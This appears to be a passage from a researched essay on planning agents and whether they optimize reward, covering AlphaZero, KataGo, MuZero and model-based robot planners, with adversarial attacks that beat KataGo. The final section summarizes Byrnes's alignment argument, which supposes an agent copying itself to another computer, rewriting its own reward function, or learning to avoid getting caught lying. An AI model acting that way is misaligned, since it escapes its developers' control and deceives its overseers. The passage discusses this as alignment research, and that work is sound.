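For the search test, only the Sokoban network has an obvious way to compute for longer, and its results improve when it does. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) gave it six extra thinking steps before its first move and it solved 4.7 per cent more levels, though the gain shrank slightly beyond sixteen steps. On the levels it solved only with extra steps, the network had otherwise greedily pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which blocked the others. The extra steps let it follow its plan instead.

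Training also led the network to take extra time to think because this increased its overall reward, although thinking itself was not rewarded. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. When they made the network wait six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and it replaced many of its circles with waiting.

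None of the three passes the retargeting test. Editing can send the mouse to some marked places, get the Craftax player to take up some activities it already knew, and make the Sokoban player take a different route to the same goal. The Sokoban player is the most informative case, because it is a working planner and even there the skill and the goal developed together. If someone edited the filters that respond to target squares so that the network pushed boxes onto another kind of tile, its rules for extending routes might carry over. Its ability to recognize which pushes get a box stuck would probably carry over less well, since whether a box is stuck depends on where it has to go. *Searching for Goals* calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban because the environment offers no other goal. Engineers who put a tree search outside the network avoid part of this problem, because from the start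 they keep the score that the search maximizes separate from the network.

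## AlphaZero and KataGo: a learned network guided by tree search

The strongest Go programs keep their search outside the network, in code that engineers wrote and can read. DeepMind set the pattern in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess, shogi and Go. The open-source programs KataGo, for Go, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), for chess, follow it. In each, a network learns from games the program plays against itself, and a fixed search procedure runs that network many times before every move. The sharpest opposition to Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target has focused on these programs, because they appear to do what the claim denies by looking ahead and playing whatever leads to a win.

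### How the search chooses a move

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give AlphaGo Zero a single network with two outputs. For a position $s$ it computes

$$(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s)$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ lists a probability for every move and $v$ estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The probabilities are a policy in the at-a-glance sense, and $v$ is a value function.

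The search, a form of *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), builds a tree of possible continuations one *simulation* at a time. For each move $a$ in the tree it stores the network's probability $P$, the number $n$ of simulations that have gone through the move (its *visits*), and the average value $Q$ of the positions those simulations reached. A simulation starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest

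$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $N$ is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks with every visit.

The simulation applies the same rule at each following position until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once. The search then passes $v$ back along the path, reversing its sign at each step because a good position for one player is bad for the other. It also updates the visit count and average value of every move on the path. When the search budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

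A small example shows what the formula does. Let $c=1$, and suppose there are only two moves. The network strongly prefers move A, with $P=0.8$, but its value is 0.2. Move B has $P=0.2$ and a value of 0.6. If those values stay fixed, the visits divide roughly like this:

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 18 | 82 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 9,802 | 2% |

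With few simulations, the bonus is large and A's high probability makes up for its lower value. Later, A gets only enough visits to keep its bonus near the gap of 0.4 between the two values. Setting $0.8\sqrt{N}/n=0.4$ gives $n=2\sqrt{N}$, so A's visits grow with the square root of the budget and its share of the visits falls towards zero.

The table slightly favors B because it assumes that both values are available to the search from the start. AlphaGo Zero gives an unvisited move a $Q$ of 0, so if the first simulation goes to A, the search does not try B until the seventh. A very small search therefore mostly repeats the move the policy already favors, while a large one mostly follows the score.

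Suppose the network's 0.6 for B is wrong, and B actually loses by force thirty moves later. The formula treats a wrong 0.6 the same as a correct one, so the search still gives B 82 per cent of 100 simulations and 98 per cent of 10,000. A longer search therefore favours the losing move more strongly, as long as the simulations end in positions that the network misjudges in the same way.

The search can correct its mistake if its simulations reach deeper positions that the network judges correctly, or if they reach finished games. AlphaGo Zero's search contains the exact rules of Go and uses them, not the network, to score finished games. MuZero and planners that rely on a learned model and a learned score lack this check. Even with correct results, the search needs many more visits to outweigh the old average. If every further visit to B returned −1 after the first 9,802, B's average would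 need about 3,270 more visits to fall to A's 0.2. A would also need more total visits than B before the program played it.

The location test therefore has two answers here. One part of the objective is a few lines of readable code that decide who won. The other is the value network, which supplies the score almost everywhere else but which nobody can read in that way.

### Training the network to copy the search

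The network starts with random weights, so its first games are nearly random too. In every position of these games, the program runs 1,600 simulations and turns the visit counts into a set of probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, with $\pi_a\propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the most visited move dominates. When the game ends, the program records the result $z$ for every position in it. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

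$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pushes the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pushes the network's probabilities towards the search's visit counts, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, and those searches provide better training targets for the network. Researchers often call this *expert iteration*, where the search is the expert and the network is the apprentice.

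The policy never learns directly from the reward. Unlike in the model-free methods that Turner's essay covers, a move becomes more probable because the search visited it often, even if the program went on to lose. The reward trains $v$, $v$ guides the search, and the search trains $\mathbf{p}$. The policy is still a set of habits, but it acquires them by imitating earlier searches.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine, without losing one. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth of Stockfish's 70 million, and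 could win only because its network directed the search to the right ones.

### Where the skill sits

Switching off the search shows how much it adds. Silver and colleagues had a fully trained AlphaGo Zero network simply play the move it gave the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the same network with search, at five seconds a move, reached 5,185. On the Elo scale, a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four. The network alone was slightly weaker than the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui and was rated 3,144. The Elo formula implies that the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games, though it is doubtful that the formula holds over so wide a gap.

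AlphaGo Zero clearly passes the search test. But these numbers don't show what percentage of its skill comes from search, because Elo has no natural zero and the bare network got almost all its skill from training to imitate searches.

Chess networks have since become much stronger with little or no lookahead. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played with search. It reached a rating of 2374 when it played its top-ranked move directly. It reached 2466 with a search one move deep, in which it evaluated the position after each legal move and picked the move that led to the best one. An earlier transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations used the same one-move search and reached 2299 in the same tournament.

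How strong this is in human terms is disputed. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses "grandmaster-level" for a Leela network called BT4. BT4 won all five of its games against one strong amateur, rated above 2100, but that is too little evidence to settle the question. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master". They point out that the transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations was rated 2895 in fast online games against people but 2299 against engines, and that nobody has tested such networks at the slow time controls where grandmasters earn their titles.

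Either way, a single pass through a network now plays better than nearly all human players. Search still adds a great deal. With the Monroe network, Leela's full engine gained over 100 Elo at each of three time controls and beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer cup. Much of the competence is therefore in the learned parts, as Shah expected of trained planners in general, and search amplifies it.

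However, a network trained to copy a search isn't necessarily good at playing without one. Miłosz and colleagues argue that visit counts are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player who won't be searching, and that such a player reaches positions the searching player would have avoided. They retrained a Leela network on the results of its own searchless games. After about two thousand steps, it solved 94.9 per cent of a large set of puzzles, up from 93.9, and played about as well as before or slightly better. A version they trained only on puzzles gained the most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo in playing strength.

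A similar conflict appears inside a smaller Leela network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that this network would choose if its computation stopped after each of its fifteen layers. In many puzzles with one clearly winning move, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, an intermediate layer ranked that move first but the final output didn't. The winning move is usually forcing, and often a sacrifice, but in 68.3 per cent of cases the network replaces it with a quiet move. Earlier research had found that the network represents moves it expects later in a line, much like the Sokoban player's routes, and Sandmann and colleagues found that this lookahead still works as usual in the forgotten puzzles.

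They suspected a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they calculated which change in the network's activations would make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied the change just before the final layer. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. In the main set of 10,000, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but no longer solved 129 others.

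This is as close to a shard as anything in these programs. A preference that worked well in ordinary games becomes active in a position where it is wrong, and outweighs a correct calculation the network has already done. But search can correct the error. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles and found that it gave the right move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. In 97.0 per cent of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was also higher after the right move than after the move it had chosen, so even a search one move deep would have corrected most of the errors. In the full engine, the safe habit still gives the winning move a low $P$, so the engine needs more simulations to find it.

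### Whether AlphaZero optimizes reward

The essayist Gwern Branwen cited AlphaZero as a counterexample to Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target. In comment threads, Gwern mocked the claim as true except in the annoying cases where a system plans or searches. Turner replied that it holds for AlphaZero too. AlphaZero learns an evaluator from a reward signal and strengthens it with tree search, but in Turner's view this doesn't make the whole system optimize the signal. It may optimize something that accompanied reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner would agree with Gwern if most of the optimization came from searching on the reward itself, as in AIXI or a program that worked backwards from every possible ending.

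Gwern's main answer was that a search that keeps expanding the tree eventually covers the whole game and scores every ending by the rules, so the network's errors stop affecting the result. On this view, the network is a cache of the search's results, which speeds up the computation without changing what it computes. Gwern also pointed out that such programs give up pieces or territory to make victory certain when ahead, and take big risks when behind. A program that maximizes its chance of winning would play this way, but one that had learned to value captured pieces for their own sake wouldn't.

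Part of this dispute is about words. Turner counts a system as a reward optimizer if it would take reward without doing the task. The Go simulator offers no such choice, because winning is the only way to get the reward, so the claims that AlphaZero optimizes reward and that it optimizes winning predict the same moves. Gwern's evidence from sacrifices counts strongly against capturing pieces as the goal, but it can't show whether the goal is winning or reward.

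The rest depends on the amount of search, and Gwern is right about what happens as it grows without limit. The bonus in the selection formula grows with $\sqrt{N}$ for any move the search neglects. So every move with a non-zero probability gets unlimited visits as the budget grows, as does every such move in the positions below it. Since Go games in this system must end within 722 moves, the search would eventually reach every ending. Inferior moves would take a vanishing share of the visits, as move A did, and the averages would approach the true result under perfect play.

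No real search comes close to this limit. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and the largest search in the experiments below made ten million visits per move. At these search sizes, most simulations end in unfinished positions, which are scored by the network's estimates. The cache analogy is also somewhat inaccurate here, because a cache normally stores answers that have already been computed correctly. AlphaZero's network has to estimate answers for positions that nobody has searched, and its estimates come from its training history, which Turner emphasizes.

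Turner's proposed criterion, the fraction of the computation that comes from search at run time, is hard to apply. Nearly all of the computation in an AlphaZero move consists of passes through the network on positions chosen by the search, so the fraction depends on whether one counts those passes as search or as network. It seems more useful to ask how often the search overturns the network's first choice, and whether it does so because it reached finished games or because of further estimates by the same network. If the network misjudges a family of positions, a search that relies on the network's estimates can replace a good first choice with a bad one.

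### When the walls move

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, built a small example in which the network is wrong but the search has correct information. An agent starts in the top left corner of an 8×8 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right. Two horizontal walls block the way, each with a gap at one end. They trained AlphaZero with the gaps on the left and then the right, and tested it with the gaps in other places. The search used a correct map of the test maze, but the network's only input was the agent's coordinates, so it could not detect the change.

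This is a clean version of the conflict test, since following the old route and reaching the goal now require different moves. In the mazes with both gaps switched, standard AlphaZero did badly, and larger planning budgets barely helped. Tamassia and Böhmer note that a large enough budget would eventually correct the network's errors. But the agent in their example keeps planning to walk into a gap that is now closed. Walking into the wall has no penalty, and the network still gives the square in front of it a high value. Only the discount, which reduces a reward by 5 per cent for every step of delay, lowers that value, so the search can use its whole budget repeatedly simulating the same move into the wall.

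They then changed the search but not the trained network. The new version follows its highest value estimates greedily, keeps the useful part of its tree from one move to the next, and never revisits a position within a single line of play. It solved the switched mazes even with small budgets. The last change mattered most. Without it, the agent scored close to zero at every budget they tried, and a tree of 512 positions didn't get around the wall.

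Both versions had the same learned habits and the same goal, but only one reliably reached it. So whether a system behaves as if it had a target depends partly on how well its search recovers from the evaluator's errors, which the fraction of computation spent on search doesn't measure. The toy grid exaggerates this problem because its network doesn't receive the whole grid as input, whereas KataGo's network receives the whole board.

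### Beating KataGo by playing badly

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs to exploit KataGo, which plays far above the level of any human. Their adversary learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. During its own tree search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the network's weights. Training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, so it clearly hadn't just become better at Go.

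The first adversary exploited passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary reached positions where KataGo passed while behind under the scoring rules it was using. The adversary then passed and won. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo's network without search. Against a very small search of 8 visits, it won 88 per cent when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15 per cent when it used an approximation that needed less compute. Search should fix this kind of error quickly, because the game is one pass from ending and the rules score the finished game correctly.

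Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass early and trained a second adversary. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it all. KataGo does not react until it is too late. This "cyclic attack" won all 1,048 games against the network without search and 95.7 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which they estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of games against KataGo with 10 million visits, without the rule against early passing.

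More search helps KataGo by its own measure, so it weakly passes the search test here. But its search budget had to grow about 2,400-fold to cut its losses by less than a quarter. In the exchange with Turner, Gwern dismissed these attacks as irrelevant because programs without planning tend to be even more vulnerable. The bare network did lose every game, which supports that claim. The results also show how far a superhuman search can be from the limit that Gwern's main argument depends on.

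After the attack became known, KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The networks with the extra training never lost to the original adversary. But when they trained that adversary further, using 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence, its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent. They also found another weakness, the *gift attack*, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

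The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against KataGo. The final KataGo could beat every earlier adversary but not a new one. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks process a board. The transformer also lost to cyclic attacks.

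| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, early passing forbidden | cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more such training | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | cyclic, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
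| After nine rounds of arms race | cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. The adversaries differ, so the rows don't form a single curve of losses against search. But every defended version still lost a large share of its games at settings well above human strength, which Tseng and colleagues put at about 64 visits.

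Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is responsible. A program that plays only itself may learn a way of judging whether stones are safe that fails badly for rings, and never play the games that would expose the failure. Small variations in the ring's shape defeat each new defence, though they look almost the same to a human player. KataGo seems to learn each variation separately rather than the general rule, which amateurs pick up easily.

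KataGo is still pursuing a win when it loses its ring, unlike the mouse that walked to the corner and ignored the cheese. So the loss doesn't show a shard-like habit beating the goal of winning, as a failure of the conflict test would. A system can have a clear goal and still make terrible mistakes because it believes something false, and a defender of the aiming frame will say that this is all that happened. On that reading, KataGo's beliefs are in the value network and its goal is in the scoring rules.

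That division isn't entirely clean, because the network's estimate has both roles. Training makes $v$ a prediction of who will win. The search then maximizes $v$, and at any realistic compute budget it rarely has anything else to go by. An error in the prediction therefore has the same effect as an error in the goal. The shard-style account explains where these errors occur, because they come from what did and didn't happen in the program's own games. But it doesn't describe the whole program well, because the search applies the same score to every line of play it considers, which fits the other account better.

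### Changing what counts as a win

Gwern also remarked that the search would just as readily lose if losing scored higher. This is in effect a prediction about the retargeting test. The earlier Stockfish example, in which someone asks a chess engine to finish with as many pawns as possible, is a good way to examine it. Although the example is a thought experiment, the design of the engines shows how it would go.

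The 2016 Stockfish would be the easier engine to change. Silver and colleagues describe its evaluation as a weighted sum of hand-written features, $v(s,w)=\phi(s)^{\top}w$, such as the number of pieces, pawn structure and king safety. An engineer could set every weight to zero except the one for pawns. The search would then use its speed to collect and protect pawns, at least as far ahead as it can calculate. Some of its shortcuts would no longer work well. One skips lines by assuming that passing would be worse than moving, which is usually true for a player trying to win, but a player who only wants to keep pawns safe would often prefer to pass.

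Current versions would take more work to change because they have no pawn weight to increase. Sandmann and colleagues recount that Stockfish made a small neural network its main evaluation in 2020 and removed the hand-written one entirely in 2023. It still reports an advantage in "pawns", but a score of 1.0 now means a 50 per cent chance of winning, according to *Interpretation of the Stockfish evaluation*.

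The search is easier to reuse. Fairy-Stockfish, an engine derived from Stockfish, plays many regional and historical chess variants and lets users define their own rules. Its developers say it plays very strongly in almost all the variants it supports. This suggests that much of an alpha-beta search like Stockfish's carries over between games, though it doesn't show how well the engine would pursue an objective as odd as hoarding pawns.

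AlphaZero would be the hardest to redirect. Suppose an engineer changed only the code that scores finished games, so that the result depended on the number of pawns left. The search would apply the new rule whenever a simulation reached the end of a game. Everywhere else the value network would still predict who would win under the ordinary rules, so AlphaZero would keep playing to win by those rules until the last few moves. A milder change would be to count a stalemate as a win, as in Shatranj, an ancestor of chess (*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, 2020). If only the scoring code changed, AlphaZero would play a stalemate that was one move away, but it would still treat a position that led to stalemate twenty moves later as a draw.

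The engineer could go further and replace the value network with a simple count of pawns. That would change what the search scores but leave the learned probabilities $P$, which are still higher for moves that win ordinary games. Suppose a move that saves a pawn has $P=0.001$, and the main alternative has a value of 0.2. With $c=1$ and an unvisited move's $Q$ at 0, the search first tries the pawn move only when $0.001\sqrt{N}$ exceeds about 0.2, which takes roughly 42,000 simulations. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 per move in training. The engineer could flatten the probabilities, but then the search would spread its simulations over every legal move and lose the selectivity that let AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching a thousandth as many positions.

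AlphaZero therefore only partly passes the retargeting test. Changing the objective takes a few lines, and in the limit Gwern describes, those lines would be enough. At realistic search budgets, $P$ and $v$ still encode the old goal, and they contain most of the program's skill. DeepMind handled new games by retraining. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on about five thousand specialized processors. The trained player is much harder to retarget than the training procedure, which can be applied to almost any game whose rules someone can write down.

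## MuZero and planners that rely on a learned model and a learned score

AlphaZero can look ahead because engineers gave it the rules of the game. Most tasks outside board games don't come with explicit rules. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model from experience to use in place of the rules, and runs much the same tree search in that model. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new state of the art on Atari video games. Engineers still wrote the search, but neural networks predict nearly every number it uses.

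### Searching inside a learned model

MuZero has three learned functions, which Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe before testing what planning adds. An encoder $h$ turns everything observed so far into a hidden state, a block of numbers with no fixed meaning. A dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward received on the way. A prediction function $f$ gives action probabilities and a value estimate for any hidden state:

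$$s^0=h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,s^k=g_\theta(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad \pi^k,v^k=f_\theta(s^k)$$

Here $k$ counts imagined steps. A simulation that stops $\ell$ steps ahead gives its plan the score

$$r^1+\gamma r^2+\dots+\gamma^{\ell-1}r^{\ell}+\gamma^{\ell}v^{\ell}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. In Go all the reward comes at the end, so the score depends almost entirely on $v$. In an Atari game points arrive along the way, and the predicted rewards matter more.

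Training moves the predicted reward toward the real one and the action probabilities toward the search's visit counts, as in AlphaZero. It moves the value toward the next few real rewards plus the search's estimate of everything after them. The hidden state doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen, so it can leave out details that affect none of the three predictions.

Real reward therefore influences MuZero's decisions only through training. Even the result of an imagined finished game is only one more prediction.

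### What planning adds

Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that used deep search for some purposes and not others. They tested these versions on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board and controlling simulated bodies. In the table, an untrained network scores 0 and the full system scores 100.

| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
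| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and to choose actions at test time | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training, when it produced better examples for the network to copy and led the agent into more useful situations. In most tasks, the network had already learned most of what search could find, so switching off search after training reduced performance only slightly. The drop was large in Go and in one of the control tasks.

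More search at test time didn't reliably help either. The median score was 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations per action than with the agents' usual budgets, mostly 50 or fewer. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator of the task raised the median by only about 2 points.

The most revealing result came from switching to breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy's probabilities. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations try each one once, and the agent then takes the action with the highest value. This agent did substantially worse than one that just followed the policy, even with the exact simulator. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that the value function was unreliable for actions the policy rarely takes.

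He, Moerland and colleagues, in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2024), found the same weakness in the learned model. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. From many situations, they listed every possible sequence of eight actions for the pole and four for the other tasks, and compared the reward each sequence earned with the reward the model predicted. The predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training also poorly predicted the performance of the better policies that the same agents learned later. An agent can hardly find a better policy by planning if its model doesn't predict that the policy will do better.

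To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues then ran the search without the policy's guidance and replaced the value network with random continuations inside the model. Unguided search worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. With the policy's guidance restored, planning beat the policy alone in two of the three tasks, but by much less than it did with an exact model. They concluded that the policy keeps the search in the region where the model is accurate.

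AlphaZero's policy also guides its search, but the search would still use the correct rules of chess without it. MuZero plans with a learned model that can be wrong, and its policy helps protect the search from the model's mistakes. This complicates the view that search is goal-directed and that learned habits, such as the policy, hold it back, because MuZero's search is worse at pursuing the goal without the policy's guidance.

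### Why a larger search finds larger mistakes

Suppose a planner compares one familiar plan with some unfamiliar ones and picks the plan with the highest learned score. The familiar plan is worth 0.6, and its score is 0.6. Each unfamiliar plan is worth 0.4, and its score is 0.4 plus an independent random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Unfamiliar plans considered | Average highest estimate among them | Chance the planner picks one | Average real result |
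|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 21% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 90% | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | nearly 100% | 0.40 |

The estimates are equally accurate in every row, but each row gives the planner more errors to choose from, and taking the maximum selects the largest overestimate. The planner's own score therefore rises with each row while its real results get worse. For $N$ equally good plans with normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning estimate is too high by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This approximation is for large $N$; at 100 plans it gives $3.0\sigma$, while the true figure is $2.5\sigma$.

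Real planners differ from the example in ways that can make overestimates less or more likely. Similar plans tend to share errors, so a thousand of them give fewer than a thousand independent chances of an overestimate. But many planners concentrate each round of search around the best plans from the previous round, which leads them to overestimates faster than random sampling would.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in simulated robots, using two similar algorithms. TD-MPC2 plans by sampling sequences of three actions, scoring them much as MuZero does, and sampling again around the best ones. It then carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. MR.Q learns a similar model but uses it only to build a better internal representation, and chooses actions with an ordinary policy. Chang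 and colleagues gave MR.Q the same planner. Its predictions were about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, but planning lowered its performance on 16 of 17 tasks, while it improved TD-MPC2 on 12.

They trace this to a mismatch in how the value function learns. The recorded experience contains the planner's actions, but the training update uses the value function's estimate for the action the policy network would have taken next. If the agent never took that action, no real reward corrects an estimate that is too high. They compared estimated values with the rewards the agents later earned and found that adding the planner to MR.Q introduced overestimates in nearly every task. The one task where planning helped had the smallest overestimate.

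Their remedy is to train ten value functions and always believe the lowest:

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\min_{i\in\{1,\dots,10\}}Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

The planner also uses the lowest of the ten estimates when it scores plans. In the numerical example, the lowest of ten independent estimates of an unfamiliar plan would average about 0.25, so the planner would almost never choose an unfamiliar plan over the familiar one, which would keep its score of 0.6 because its estimates agree. The results below are average scores on four benchmarks and are comparable only within a row.

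| Benchmark | MR.Q without search | With search added | With search and ten value functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

With the remedy, search helps on three benchmarks, but on the Control Suite the agent without search still scores slightly higher. The remedy also can't remove an error that all ten value functions share. Because they learn from the same experience, they would probably share a systematic error like KataGo's misjudgment of rings.

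### Failures of search and failures of scoring

Besides overestimates, planners can fail because they never try the plan that would score highest. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of situations in which only one of ten actions leads onward and the other nine rule out any reward. A planner that samples 1,000 random sequences of three actions finds the right one 63 per cent of the time. With sequences of ten actions, its chance falls to about one in ten million, even if its model and value function are perfect.

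Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, devised a way to tell search failures from scoring failures. They studied planners for simulated robot tasks that are given a picture of the desired result. Each planner uses a *world model*, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, to predict the outcome of each candidate plan, then scores the plan by the distance between that prediction and the goal picture. When a planner fails, Jia and colleagues take a sequence of actions known to work and score it the same way. If that sequence scores better than everything the planner tried, the search is at fault, but if the planner's own bad plan still scores better, the scoring is at fault.

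The cause of failure depended on the task. When the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position, 17 of 20 failures came from the search. In Metaworld, a set of tasks such as opening doors, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. The score there ranked a random success above a random failure 94 per cent of the time when applied to real outcomes, but only 54 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, when applied to the model's predicted outcomes. In one case, the model predicted that the planner's action would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

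Quadrupling the search brought real outcomes closer to the goal only where the search had caused the failure, and the improvement was clear for only one of the two world models. Where the scoring had caused the failure, Jia and colleagues did better without the model. They retrieved recorded demonstrations that started and ended in similar positions, then carried out the average of their actions. This solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among the demonstrations. They also degraded the block-pushing world models by storing their numbers less precisely, which turned most failures on that task into scoring failures.

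A score can also be exact and still mislead a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove this with a point that moves along the curve $y=x^2$ towards $x=2$. Its squared distance from the goal is

$$D(x)=(x-2)^2+(x^2-4)^2$$

At $x=-1.5$ the distance is 15.3. To reach the goal, the point has to cross the bottom of the valley at $x=0$, where the distance is 20. If a planner can move only a short way before it checks the distance, every move it considers increases it. The planner therefore never moves, even though its predictions are perfect and it always finds the best short plan.

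Liu and colleagues therefore kept the world model and the search the same and changed the target. They looked through the model's training data for a trajectory that led from a similar start to a similar goal, and gave the planner an image from early in that trajectory as its target. The average success rate over four tasks rose from 9.2 to 59.8 per cent, so the original objective had greatly limited what the planner could achieve with this world model. Two rounds of search with the nearby target beat thirty rounds with the final goal on every task.

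### Reward scores what happened, value scores the plan

Chang and colleagues treat the gap between learned values and real reward as a defect to fix. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of planning agents that learn by reinforcement, sees it as a central reason why such agents are hard to align. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that a reward function can only respond to what the agent has already done, so the agent must use its learned value function to decide whether a new plan is worth trying. If the plan goes badly, the reward will correct the value function afterward. That is good enough for most plans, but not if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or to rewrite its own reward function.

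Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug. Taking it would feel wonderful, so the brain's reward function would rate it highly, but many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicts. Their value function rates the drug low, and they act on that rating. Some people go further and in effect edit their reward function to match their values, by taking a medicine such as naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. We admire this in people, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent disabling it.

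The example clearly shows that people judge a plan before any reward arrives. It is weaker evidence that value and reward conflict in the long run. An accurate value function would include the years of misery that addiction brings, so it might also give the drug a low value.

*The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI, makes a stronger argument. Many value functions fit the same history of reward, just as the goals of reaching doors and reaching red things both fitted the training mazes. An agent that loses reward whenever someone catches it lying might learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. A capable planner also searches through untried plans, where a learned value is least reliable. The robot experiments support this last point, at least for much simpler systems.

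Byrnes agrees with Turner that an agent needn't pursue its reward, but he replaces Turner's collection of shards with one learned function that scores every plan. This matches MuZero's design, which has a single value function, though MuZero's policy also affects which plans that function scores.

The 2025 essay is a reply to David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the strongest future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years, and to plan with a world model that predicts the effects of their actions, including reward. They propose letting users shape the reward to keep these agents useful. If a user asks to get fitter, a network could turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked,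 then be gradually adjusted according to the user's satisfaction. They argue that developers could use such feedback to correct a bad reward function before it did serious harm, though they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investor Sequoia Capital, Silver's new company takes *Welcome to the Era of Experience* as its guide and trains agents with no human data.

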